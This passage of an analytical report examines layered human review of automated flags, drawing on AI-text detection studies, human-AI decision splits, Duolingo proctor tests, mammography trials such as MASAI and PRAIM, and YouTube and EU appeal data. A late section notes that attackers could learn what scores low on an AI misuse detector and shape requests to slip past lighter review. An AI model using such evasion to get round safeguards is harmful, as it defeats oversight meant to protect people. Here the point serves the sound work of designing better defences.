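In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are effective and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to judge 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. Readers who seldom used language models did about as well as guessing. But the majority vote of five readers who often used them for writing was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. This group outperformed most of the automated detectors in the study, even on articles that the researchers had paraphrased or altered to seem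 more human.

The readers had no special training for the task, so finding good reviewers with a short qualifying test might be cheaper than training them in a course. The result comes from only a handful of people, though, and may not hold for every frequent user. The experiment also used only about 150 human-written articles, too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of zero from one of 1%. That difference would matter a great deal to a university with thousands of honest students.

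A panel of five would also cost 273,500 units to read all 10,940 flags in the running example, at 5 units a reading. Even if the panel never made a mistake, it would save only about 226,000 units overall, less than the 249,900 saved by the single, fallible reviewer. One skilled reader who was nearly as good as the panel would save much more.

### Choosing which decisions people make

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested different ways to divide decisions between people and AI. In their online experiment, participants judged whether statements were true or false, and the AI model GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true.

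The researchers first measured how accurate people were after seeing each level of AI confidence. They call this function *V(x)*, where *x* is the AI's estimate. If *x* is well calibrated, simply following the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The rule is then to automate a decision when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and to leave it to a person otherwise. If the AI is 95% sure and people who see that estimate are right 90% of the time, for example, the decision should be automatic. This resembles the referral band described earlier, but it uses the measured accuracy of people at each score instead of assuming that a reviewer is equally good throughout the band.

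When the AI was confident, people did worse than they would have by following it. The researchers used this result to predict the accuracy of five designs and then tested all five in a second experiment. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy.

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest and see the AI's estimate | Best design overall |
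| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest without the estimate | No detectable difference from the best design |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | Best design without automation |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of estimate | No detectable difference from showing the full estimate |
| People decide everything without AI | Significantly worse than with the estimate |

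Most of the gain came from giving people the right cases. Showing them the AI's estimate on those cases added almost nothing, which makes sense because an estimate near 50% contains little information. The estimate does help if a law or company policy requires a person to make every decision, because people then also see it on cases where the AI is confident.

The participants gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues trace most of the problem to overconfidence. People trusted their own impression of a statement too much, but they responded about as strongly to the AI's estimate as they should have. They also put in less effort when the AI's estimate was confident, though this only slightly affected the quality of their judgments. The apparent contradiction with the experiments on automation bias can arise because the radiology experiments focused on cases where the advice was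 wrong, while this one averaged over all the advice. As the earlier example with 78% accuracy shows, the same person can appear too trusting by one measure and too sceptical by the other.

The best division of work between people and models changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With the newer model, the best design would leave people a much smaller but still substantial share of statements, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than automating everything.

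The second experiment is an unusually strong test because the researchers made their predictions before running it, but it used the same task and the same kind of participant as the first. Like the basic version of learning to defer, the rule above counts both kinds of error equally, and it would need a very large sample where real cases are rare.

### Requiring independent evidence

Reviewers can also get clearer instructions about what justifies upholding a flag. Duolingo, which runs an online English test, uses software that analyses typing rhythm to detect *copy-typing*, in which a test taker types out an answer from another source. The software flags about 1% of people who aren't copying. Human proctors then review a recording of the session and decide whether to uphold the flag.

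Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, secretly added fake flags to the test sessions of people who had already received certified scores. The software had not flagged these sessions, and proctors had found no misconduct in them. When proctors reviewed the sessions with the fake flags, they rejected the flags only 50% of the time. The test takers' results were not affected.

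Duolingo then changed the guidelines. The old ones listed irregular typing as suspicious behaviour, so a proctor could confirm the software's finding with much the same evidence. The new version removed that item, added the presence of an outside resource, and told proctors not to uphold a flag unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second round a few months later, proctors rejected 71% of the fake flags, but they also rejected 13% of the genuine ones, up from 9%.

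Belzak and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between false positives and misses, but they don't know which genuine flags were correct. The figures also fit a more favourable explanation, in which proctors never rejected a correct flag. Suppose that about 18% of the genuine flags were false positives and that proctors rejected these as often as the fake ones. They would then have rejected 9% of genuine flags under the old guidelines (half of 18%) and 13% under the new ones (71% of 18%), which matches the reported figures. The study therefore contains no clear evidence that the new guidelines caused more misses, though it doesn't rule this out.

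The new rule could be worthwhile even if every genuine flag was correct, which would mean it lost four more real cases in 100. In the running example, the same changes would clear about 2,100 more false positives and lose 38 more hits. That would save money as long as a miss cost less than about 55 times as much as a false positive.

The real rejection rates for false positives are probably lower than 50% and 71%. The fake flags were on sessions that the software had given low scores, equivalent on average to a probability of about 0.2%. A real false positive gets a high score, and the behaviour that raised the score may also look suspicious to a proctor. The face-recognition experiment avoided this problem by using the algorithms' actual errors.

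The comparison between the two rounds is also less reliable than a randomised trial. Each round used a different set of 170 sessions, and something other than the guidelines could have changed in the months between them. All three researchers work for Duolingo, and nobody appears to have repeated the test elsewhere.

Rejection rates also differed by nationality. In the first round, proctors rejected 68% of fake flags on test takers from the United States, Canada and France, but only 18% on Chinese test takers and 40% on Indian test takers. In the second round, the rates were 87%, 71% and 58%. Only the improvement for Chinese test takers was statistically significant, and each group had no more than 30 people per round. Even so, a second check can reject 50% of false flags on average while giving one group of innocent people almost no protection.

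### Adding test cases to the queue

Fake flags can measure reviewers' performance, and test cases with known answers may also improve it. Airports already use similar tests, in which X-ray software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to a traveller's bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must attend further training.

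Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding cases with known answers helps people find rare targets. Their 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. Adding 50 test displays with feedback raised the share of real targets that the students found. Scattering the test displays through the session worked about as well as putting them in one block. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

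The experiment replicates an earlier result by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect and found that only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked. The burst also increased false alarms in their study, but not among Becker's students. Other researchers have tried forcing people to wait before answering, showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, and splitting the image in two, but none of these worked.

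Test cases seem to work by making targets feel more common. Becker and colleagues found that feedback alone could not explain the benefit, which was mostly limited to targets resembling those in the test cases. When students searched for both Ts and Os, frequent tests with one letter did little to help them find the other. A company that tests its reviewers with last year's jailbreaks might therefore make them better at recognising those jailbreaks without helping them notice a new method.

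Adding one test case for every five real ones would have a moderate cost. In the running example, it would add 2,188 readings, or 10,940 units. The reviewer wrongly clears 47.5 real cases, so the tests would recover their cost if they prevented about one in nine of those errors. It is uncertain whether they would, because most of the evidence comes from students searching for simple shapes. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every image.

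### Adding a second reviewer who hasn't seen the verdict

A second reviewer can recover some of the first one's misses, as long as the two don't tend to miss the same cases. Becker and colleagues cite two studies of searches for rare targets, one in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and one in which it did not. In the second, the two people searched together, so they could easily have influenced each other.

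Hiding the first verdict should make the second judgment more independent. The experiments above support this indirectly, since a false flag was enough to make proctors accuse people whose sessions had looked innocent before. In Agarwal's experiment, hiding the AI's estimate on uncertain cases did no detectable harm. But none of these studies ran the most direct test, which would randomly assign reviewers of the same flagged cases to see the verdict or not.

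Blind review also takes longer, because a flag tells the reviewer where to look. In Kim's aneurysm study, readers took an average of 179 seconds per scan without the AI's marks and 136 seconds with them. A similar increase would add about 17,500 units to the cost of review in the running example. The reviewer could offset that by clearing 83.5% of the false positives instead of 80%.

A reviewer who doesn't see the AI's marks may also miss real cases, which could do much more harm. In Kim's study, inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the AI. Very experienced readers found 94% without it and 97% with it. Blind review therefore seems to suit experienced reviewers best, although false flags also influenced them least.

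## Trials of layered reading in breast-cancer screening

Most of the experiments in the last section tested reviewers in short sessions, on cases that researchers had chosen. Breast-cancer screening programmes have used second readers in daily work for decades, and doctors eventually learn the true status of many women whom the readers cleared.

### How follow-up reveals misses

A woman whose screening missed a tumour often comes back with a lump, whereas usually nobody finds out when a detector of AI misuse misses an attempt. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next round, or within about two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Cancer registries record these diagnoses, so researchers can match them to the earlier mammograms and count them.

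The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of missed cancers, because some of these tumours were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a Swiss study, radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms and judged that the screeners had potentially missed 31.1% of the interval cancers. The other 68.9% showed nothing suspicious even in hindsight. Such shares depend on how much the reviewing radiologists know about the later tumour.

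Counts of interval cancers also leave out some real misses. A slow-growing tumour missed in one round may cause no symptoms before the next, when finding it counts as a success for screening. Randomised trials reduce the problem of new, fast-growing tumours, since chance should give both groups a similar number, but they don't solve the problem of missed slow-growing ones.

### Double reading and the consensus conference

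European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In Germany they do so independently, and if either finds the mammogram suspicious, the case goes to a *consensus conference*, where the two readers and a head radiologist decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reader catches cancers that the first missed but also adds false positives, many of which the conference then clears.

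*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for each stage of reading at 12 German sites. Radiologists used AI on more than half of the examinations, but the stages are the same as in ordinary double reading.

| Stage | Women | Share in whom doctors found cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 461,818 | 0.6% |
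| Discussed at a consensus conference | 54,337 | 5.3% |
| Recalled for tests | 19,330 | 14.9% |
| Advised to have a biopsy | 4,824 | 59.6% |

Radiologists at the conference clear almost two thirds of the cases they discuss, sometimes wrongly. In the Swiss study, they had discussed the examinations of 26.1% of the women who later had interval cancers, compared with about 10% of all examinations. They sent about half of these women for tests, which found no cancer. They cleared the other half, who accounted for about one in eight interval cancers, although the abnormality they dismissed may not have been the tumour that appeared later.

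In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis suggesting that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At their assumed speed of 50 examinations an hour, each additional cancer takes about 45 hours of a second radiologist's time. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, which is a strong reason to use second readers only where they are likely to find something.

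### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

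The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 to 10. Radiologists could see the score throughout, but they looked at the images first without the marks and then with them. They had instructions to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive. A radiologist still read every examination and decided whether to recall each woman.

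Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The last row of the table comes from the earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered the first 80,020 women.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
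| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI arrangement non-inferior if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. They accepted this margin because the arrangement would also save work. The ratio of the interval-cancer rate in the AI group to that in the comparison group was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the result narrowly met the standard. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be chance.

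The improvement in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031) but less meaningful than it seems, because most of it comes from finding more tumours at screening and only a smaller part from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the 80 extra cancers would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78.5%. Some of the extra tumours would probably have been found in a later round, and some might never have caused harm.

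The reduction in work is large and certain. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings. At 50 readings an hour, this saves about 740 hours for 40,000 women. Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time, and the percentage of hours saved is probably below 44%, because nearly all the omitted readings were of examinations with low scores, which are probably quicker to read. In the German programme, which used different software, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag.

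### Which part of the arrangement did the work

In MASAI's AI group, software determined which examinations got a second reader, and the radiologists knew the scores, saw the marks and had the recall instruction. The trial measured the combined effect of these differences between its two groups. A less accurate program with the same rules might have done as well, and so might the same program without marks. Separating the effects would take more groups, such as one with marks and double reading for everybody.

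Some of the answer can be worked out from the cancers found at each score:

| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The meta-analysis figure of 0.44 per 1,000 implies that a second reader adds roughly 9% to the cancers the first one finds. If the same percentage applies at low scores, second readings of the 36,815 examinations with scores below 10 would have found about three more cancers, or one per 11,000 readings. The true number could be higher, since tumours with low scores may be harder to see. Triage only removes readings, so it explains the saving in work but not the extra cancers found, which must come from the marks, the scores, the recall instruction or chance.

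Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected fewer false positives among low-scoring exams. They also expected fewer missed cancers among high-scoring exams, because the low-prevalence effect weakens where cancer is common.

The same influence could cause automation bias. Lång and colleagues argue that it did no harm because the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. But that rate can only show whether radiologists followed wrong flags. If a wrongly low score led a radiologist to overlook a tumour, the error would appear later as an interval cancer. Interval cancers did not increase overall, but an increase at low scores could be hidden by a decrease at high ones. Counting interval cancers by AI score would show whether this happened.

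The trial's setting and design also limit its result. Sixteen radiologists at a single centre, most of them experienced, read all the mammograms, which came from one type of machine. They knew which group each examination belonged to. In the control group, the second reader could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that part of Sweden, so the trial doesn't show how the AI arrangement compares with two fully independent readers.

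### Replacing a reader or adding one

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI program each judged every examination. According to AuntMinnie, the study covered 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. The radiologists did not see the program's result until a case reached the consensus discussion. The researchers could then compare what each combination of readers would have found in the same women.

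The trade fair MEDICA reports that two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and AI found 261, and all three found 269. AI as the only reader found 246, with 55% fewer false positives than two radiologists, though people at a consensus discussion still decided whom to recall. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later found that women recalled after the discussion were more likely to have cancer if AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had.

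According to Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023), the researchers considered AI ready for use in screening. The hospital has since replaced one of its two readers with AI, and Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that this has cleared its backlog. However, the counts above omit any cancers that all three readers missed.

A smaller German study has the same limitation but gives more detail about costs. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added AI to double reading for 15,356 women. Any examination with a score of 10 went to the consensus conference, regardless of the radiologists' assessments. They also calculated what would have happened if AI had replaced one radiologist.

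| Readers | Cancers found | Discussed at the conference | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and AI (calculated) | 110 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

As a third reader, AI found ten more cancers but added 861 conference cases and 149 recalls, 139 of them false positives. Only 1.2% of the additional conference cases were cancer, compared with 7.5% of those from the two radiologists. If each of the three people at a conference costs 5 units a case, like the reviewer in the running example, the third reader would almost exactly break even at that example's prices. A real programme would need to use its own prices, but the calculation shows that an extra reader can find more cancer and still be poor value.

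AI and the radiologists also missed different types of tumour, which the number of cancers found does not show. Nine of the ten cancers that only AI found were of an invasive type that usually grows slowly, and the tenth was an early cancer that had not spread into surrounding tissue. AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

According to its manufacturer, the software used the same algorithm as the one in MASAI. It nearly halved the number of readings in Sweden but increased the conference's caseload by 61% in Germany, because the two screening programmes used its scores differently. Replacing a reader can also shift work to later steps. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a simulation with 275,900 past cases, estimated that replacing the second reader would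 raise the share of cases needing a tie-break from 3.3% to 12.3% but still reduce radiologists' total work by 30% to 45%.

AI can also check cases that radiologists have already decided to recall. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested this on 2,257 past examinations. AI would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls but lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%. About 600 women would have avoided an unnecessary recall and 17 malignant tumours would have gone undetected, or about 36 avoided recalls for each missed tumour. In the running example, one miss is as bad as 40 false positives, so this check would do slightly more harm than good.

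### An alert after the radiologist has decided

The German figures on consensus conferences come from PRAIM, the largest of these studies, which followed 463,094 women between July 2021 and February 2023. It used a program called Vara, which had two functions. One tagged examinations that looked normal. The other, a "safety net", showed an alert if a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious but the program rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

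The safety net checks the scans that radiologists did not flag, which are normally too numerous to search. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, it showed an alert for 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 therefore led to the diagnosis of a cancer that a radiologist had just dismissed. Double reading might have caught some of these cancers anyway, since the other reader could have already flagged the case when the alert appeared. It is unknown how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts concerned real tumours.

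The normal tag is harder to judge. In the AI group, radiologists still sent 8,032 of the tagged examinations to a conference, which led to 20 cancers being found and 1,885 false-positive recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the AI group would still have had a higher detection rate than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls.

The program also scored examinations in the control group, where radiologists did not see its tags. Those radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations it would have tagged normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. Radiologists in the AI group found 0.13 per 1,000 among examinations tagged normal. Seeing the tag may have made them less careful, but the numbers are small and the two groups of examinations differed from the start.

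That last difficulty affects all of PRAIM's comparisons, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. An examination counted as part of the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the viewer. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists read each examination and for the AI's prediction.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
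| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled AI's advantage in finding cancer and turned a clear increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The adjustment may well be right, since radiologists used the viewer more for examinations that the program rated normal. In a test where AI should have made no difference, the same method estimated a difference of only 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias half as large as the reported 17.6% gain could have gone unnoticed. Employees of the company that makes the program also co-wrote the study.

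Findings on recalls differ among other non-randomised studies. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, from Córdoba, Spain, detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 per 1,000 with AI, but recalls also rose, from 5.4% to 6.1%.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, averaged the results by type of study. Detection was 22% higher with AI in five non-randomised studies and 13% higher in three randomised or paired ones. They see this difference as the pattern that confounding would produce. The evidence for confounding is weak, because the interval for the randomised or paired studies runs from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase, and detection was 29% higher in MASAI alone. MASAI is still the better guide to the effect of AI, since radiologists did not choose which group each woman was in.

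### When the software changes

A newer version of Transpara had been in clinical use for about a year when Gommers and colleagues published MASAI's final results. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran the trial's version (1.7) and the newer one (2.1) on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018.

| Share given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
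|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Healthy women whom radiologists recalled | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The newer version agrees more often with the radiologists, both when they were right and when they recalled a healthy woman. It is no better at picking out interval cancers, which appear after a negative screening. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to the top score and 24 dropped out of it. The newer version might well be an improvement as a replacement for a reader, but not as a second check, where its main value lies in catching what people miss.

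A buyer who saw only the first row would have expected better results. Vendors and hospitals can easily measure performance on cancers that screening found, but people can, by definition, find those without help. The lack of progress on interval cancers may also reflect a natural limit, because many of these tumours were probably not yet visible at screening.

A high score alone also does not prevent an interval cancer. If radiologists had recalled every woman in the Norwegian data whose interval cancer scored 10, interval cancers would have fallen by 45%. MASAI used the same version of the program, but its results are not compatible with a fall of more than about 35%, probably because radiologists recalled only 416 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10 in the earlier analysis. Recalling all of them would have meant thousands of unnecessary tests, so radiologists presumably did not recall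 some women whose tumours the program had rated suspicious.

### Overdiagnosis

A correct flag can still lead to harm through *overdiagnosis*, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The woman may have unnecessary surgery or radiation, yet her case still counts as a success in the statistics. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cite estimates from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on how researchers define and measure overdiagnosis.

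The concern is greatest for cancers *in situ*, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and in some women never do. In MASAI's earlier analysis, radiologists found 41 more cancers with AI than without, and 22 of these were in situ. In PRAIM, radiologists found one additional cancer per 1,000 women with AI, and about 60% of the additional cancers were in situ. Detection of invasive cancers in PRAIM increased by 7.8%, but the confidence interval included zero.

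Interval cancer counts can show whether the extra detection prevents dangerous cancers, but they can't measure overdiagnosis, because a harmless tumour that nobody finds never leads to a diagnosis. In MASAI, the AI group had 38 interval cancers that were large or had spread locally, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 of the more aggressive types, compared with 59. This suggests that some of the extra cancers were worth finding, though the MASAI paper presents these counts as descriptive only.

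Later screening rounds would provide better evidence. If AI merely found tumours earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the following rounds, and the two groups' totals should converge. A lasting excess would point to overdiagnosis. Lång and colleagues note that the first round with a more sensitive method tends to find unusually many cancers, so one round is not enough to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis.

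False positives also affect later screening. Wang and colleagues cite American data in which 77% of women returned for screening after a correct negative result, but only 61% after a false positive that led to short-interval follow-up. In a separate study, women who did not return after a false positive had about three times the odds of an interval cancer. A second check that removes false positives may therefore prevent some missed cancers in later years, a benefit that none of the trials measured.

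### Where attackers adapt or misses stay hidden

MASAI could safely give 30,464 examinations a single reading because only six of the cancers found were among them. Tumours don't adapt to the scoring, but if an AI company gave low-scoring requests less scrutiny, attackers would have a reason to learn what scores low and write their requests accordingly. The low-scoring group would then fill up with the cases the detector handles worst. The company could add random checks of that group, but as earlier calculations showed, finding a rare miss takes an enormous number of checks.

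In MASAI, at least one trained reader reviewed every examination. The trial is therefore not evidence for leaving low-scoring cases to software alone, as most systems that screen millions of requests a day would have to do. PRAIM's calculation comes closer to testing this approach, but it can include only the cancers that radiologists found in the tagged examinations, not those they overlooked.

The largest obstacle is the lack of follow-up on missed cases. A bank learns about much of the fraud it misses because customers complain, so it could run a trial like MASAI by randomly assigning payments to different kinds of review. A company that screens for help with weapons or cyberattacks may never learn what a user did with an answer. It could still randomise and compare workloads and the number of flags that reviewers uphold. But on those measures alone, an arrangement that missed more real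 cases could look better because it would produce fewer flags and less work. To estimate misses, the company would have to plant test attacks in both groups.

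## What platform and security records show about review and appeal

Online platforms rarely publish randomised trials of their review systems, but many report how many posts they remove and how many of those removals they later reverse. Because of the pandemic, YouTube's figures for 2020 come close to experimental evidence.

### YouTube with few reviewers

YouTube's software normally flags videos for human reviewers, who find millions of them harmless every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the company sent many reviewers home in March 2020, it could either remove only the videos the remaining staff had time to check or let the software remove videos on its own. It chose the second option, knowing that the software would remove some harmless videos. For violent extremism and child safety, it also deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

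The counts below come from YouTube's quarterly reports, as given in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) and the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*. Another Tubefilter article gives the counts for late 2019.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Share of removals appealed | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
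| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 1.8% | 24,000 | 22% |
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | 2.7% | 41,000 | 25% |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | 2.9% | 161,000 | 49% |

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the share of appeals that succeeded doubled, rising by about 25 percentage points. Removals rose by 87% and reinstatements almost quadrupled. The new arrangement was already in place for part of March, in the first quarter, so the true difference may be slightly larger.

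This is good evidence that YouTube removed more harmless videos, but the missing reviewers were only one cause. The company had also lowered its standard in the two sensitive areas, where removals more than tripled, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

In the running example, losing the reviewer raises the best threshold for acting on a flag from about 0.8% to 2.4%, so an organisation in that position should act on fewer cases. YouTube acted on more, which can still be sensible if missing a violation is much worse than wrongly removing a video. YouTube had also made wrong removals less harmful by not giving strikes (formal warnings) for videos that software removed without review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules.

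Facebook apparently made the opposite choice. Tubefilter cites a report that removals on Facebook and Instagram fell in the same quarter, by almost half for child sexual abuse and by 79% for content about suicide. YouTube's wrong removals led to appeals, which can be counted, but if Facebook left more harmful posts up, these figures would reflect that only as fewer removals.

By September, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back, according to Tubefilter (2020).

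### What an appeal can correct

An appeal is a second-stage check that the person affected has to start. At YouTube, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles it, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Appeals need little staff time because reviewers check only disputed cases, which in the spring of 2020 meant about 325,000 videos instead of 11.4 million.

However, an appeal against a removal can correct only a false positive, not a harmful video that the platform missed. Most people whose videos YouTube removes don't appeal, and many have little reason to. The BBC reports that three quarters of the videos removed that spring had ten views or fewer.

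Appeals therefore replaced only a small part of the review that YouTube had lost. If the absent reviewers would have cleared two million videos that quarter, the smallest number that "millions" could mean, the 161,000 reinstatements would have corrected about 8% of the resulting errors.

The running example shows the same trade-off between cost and coverage. Suppose the organisation acts on all 10,940 flags, and 20% of the innocent people and 5% of the guilty ones appeal. The usual reviewer then reads 2,046 cases, clears 1,598 false positives and wrongly clears two or three real cases. After subtracting the cost of review, the appeals save about 65,000 units, compared with 249,900 for reviewing every flag. Each review saves more (32 units instead of 23) because innocent people are more likely to appeal. But four fifths of the innocent people don't appeal, so their cases are never reviewed.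 The appeals also save this much only if a successful appeal undoes all the harm, including the harm done while the person was waiting.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The *overturn rate* is the share of appeals that succeed. It depends on both how many decisions were wrong and who appeals, though people often read it as a measure of wrong decisions alone. The table shows three invented platforms that each remove 10,000 posts and decide every appeal correctly.

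| | Wrong removals | Appeals by people wrongly affected | Appeals by rule-breakers | Overturn rate | Share of removals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First platform | 1,000 | 200 (20% of them) | 180 (2% of them) | 53% | 10% |
| More rule-breakers appeal | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 900 (10%) | 18% | 10% |
| Twice the errors, fewer innocent people appeal | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 160 (2%) | 38% | 20% |

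The second platform is as accurate as the first, but its overturn rate is a third as high. The third makes twice as many mistakes as the first but has a lower overturn rate. Innocent people might appeal less because the process is slow, or because a removal without a strike does them little harm.

The change in YouTube's figures over time resembles the difference between the first platform and the second. For one later quarter, Google reports 9,456,987 removals, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements. The overturn rate was 15%, down from 25% in early 2020, but this fall doesn't show that removals had become more accurate. People appealed against 5.1% of removals, up from 2.7%, and the share of all removals that YouTube reversed rose slightly, from 0.67% to 0.76%.

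The same uncertainty applies to YouTube's removals in the spring of 2020. If YouTube decided the appeals correctly, at least 161,000 removals, or 1.4%, were wrong. If removals that were not appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the total was about 5.6 million. The true number is probably between these figures, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the range is too wide to determine how accurate the software was.

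### Complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people in the European Union a legal right to appeal online platforms' moderation decisions. Article 20 requires platforms, apart from small ones, to handle these complaints free of charge. People can also complain when a platform refuses to remove something they reported. These complaints can reveal misses, but only those that someone has reported.

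Article 20 also requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms from making those decisions by automated means alone. This rule does not cover the original decision, so a platform may let software remove a post and involve a person only after the user complains, much as YouTube did in 2020.

The law doesn't specify how closely staff must look at each complaint. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome in the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. At three minutes each, reading them would take about 2.3 million hours, or about 2,300 people working full-time for six months. Companies of this size can afford that. But a platform could instead have staff approve a machine's recommendations in a few seconds each, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that this would correct far fewer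 errors.

Platforms reversed 39.1% of these decisions, at least in part. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a lower figure, 30% of 165 million appealed decisions, for the whole period since the Act took effect. The average hides very large differences:

| Service | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Decisions reversed |
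|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17,815,060 | Not reported |

Maynard calls the reversal rate the nearest thing in the DSA to a "self-graded error rate", but the invented platforms above show why treating it as an error rate is risky. A shop that loses a product listing has a strong financial reason to complain and can often correct the problem, while a teenager who loses a comment may not bother. YouTube's rate could be low because its original decisions are good, because its complaint reviewers are reluctant to reverse them, or because it receives many hopeless complaints. The last explanation has some support, because YouTube suspended users 1.5 million times for manifestly unfounded complaints, over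 90% of all such suspensions. However, YouTube itself judged those complaints unfounded.

### When an outside body decides

Article 21 lets people take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform, but few do. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints decided. The bodies reached 7,770 decisions, and 85.5% went against the platform.

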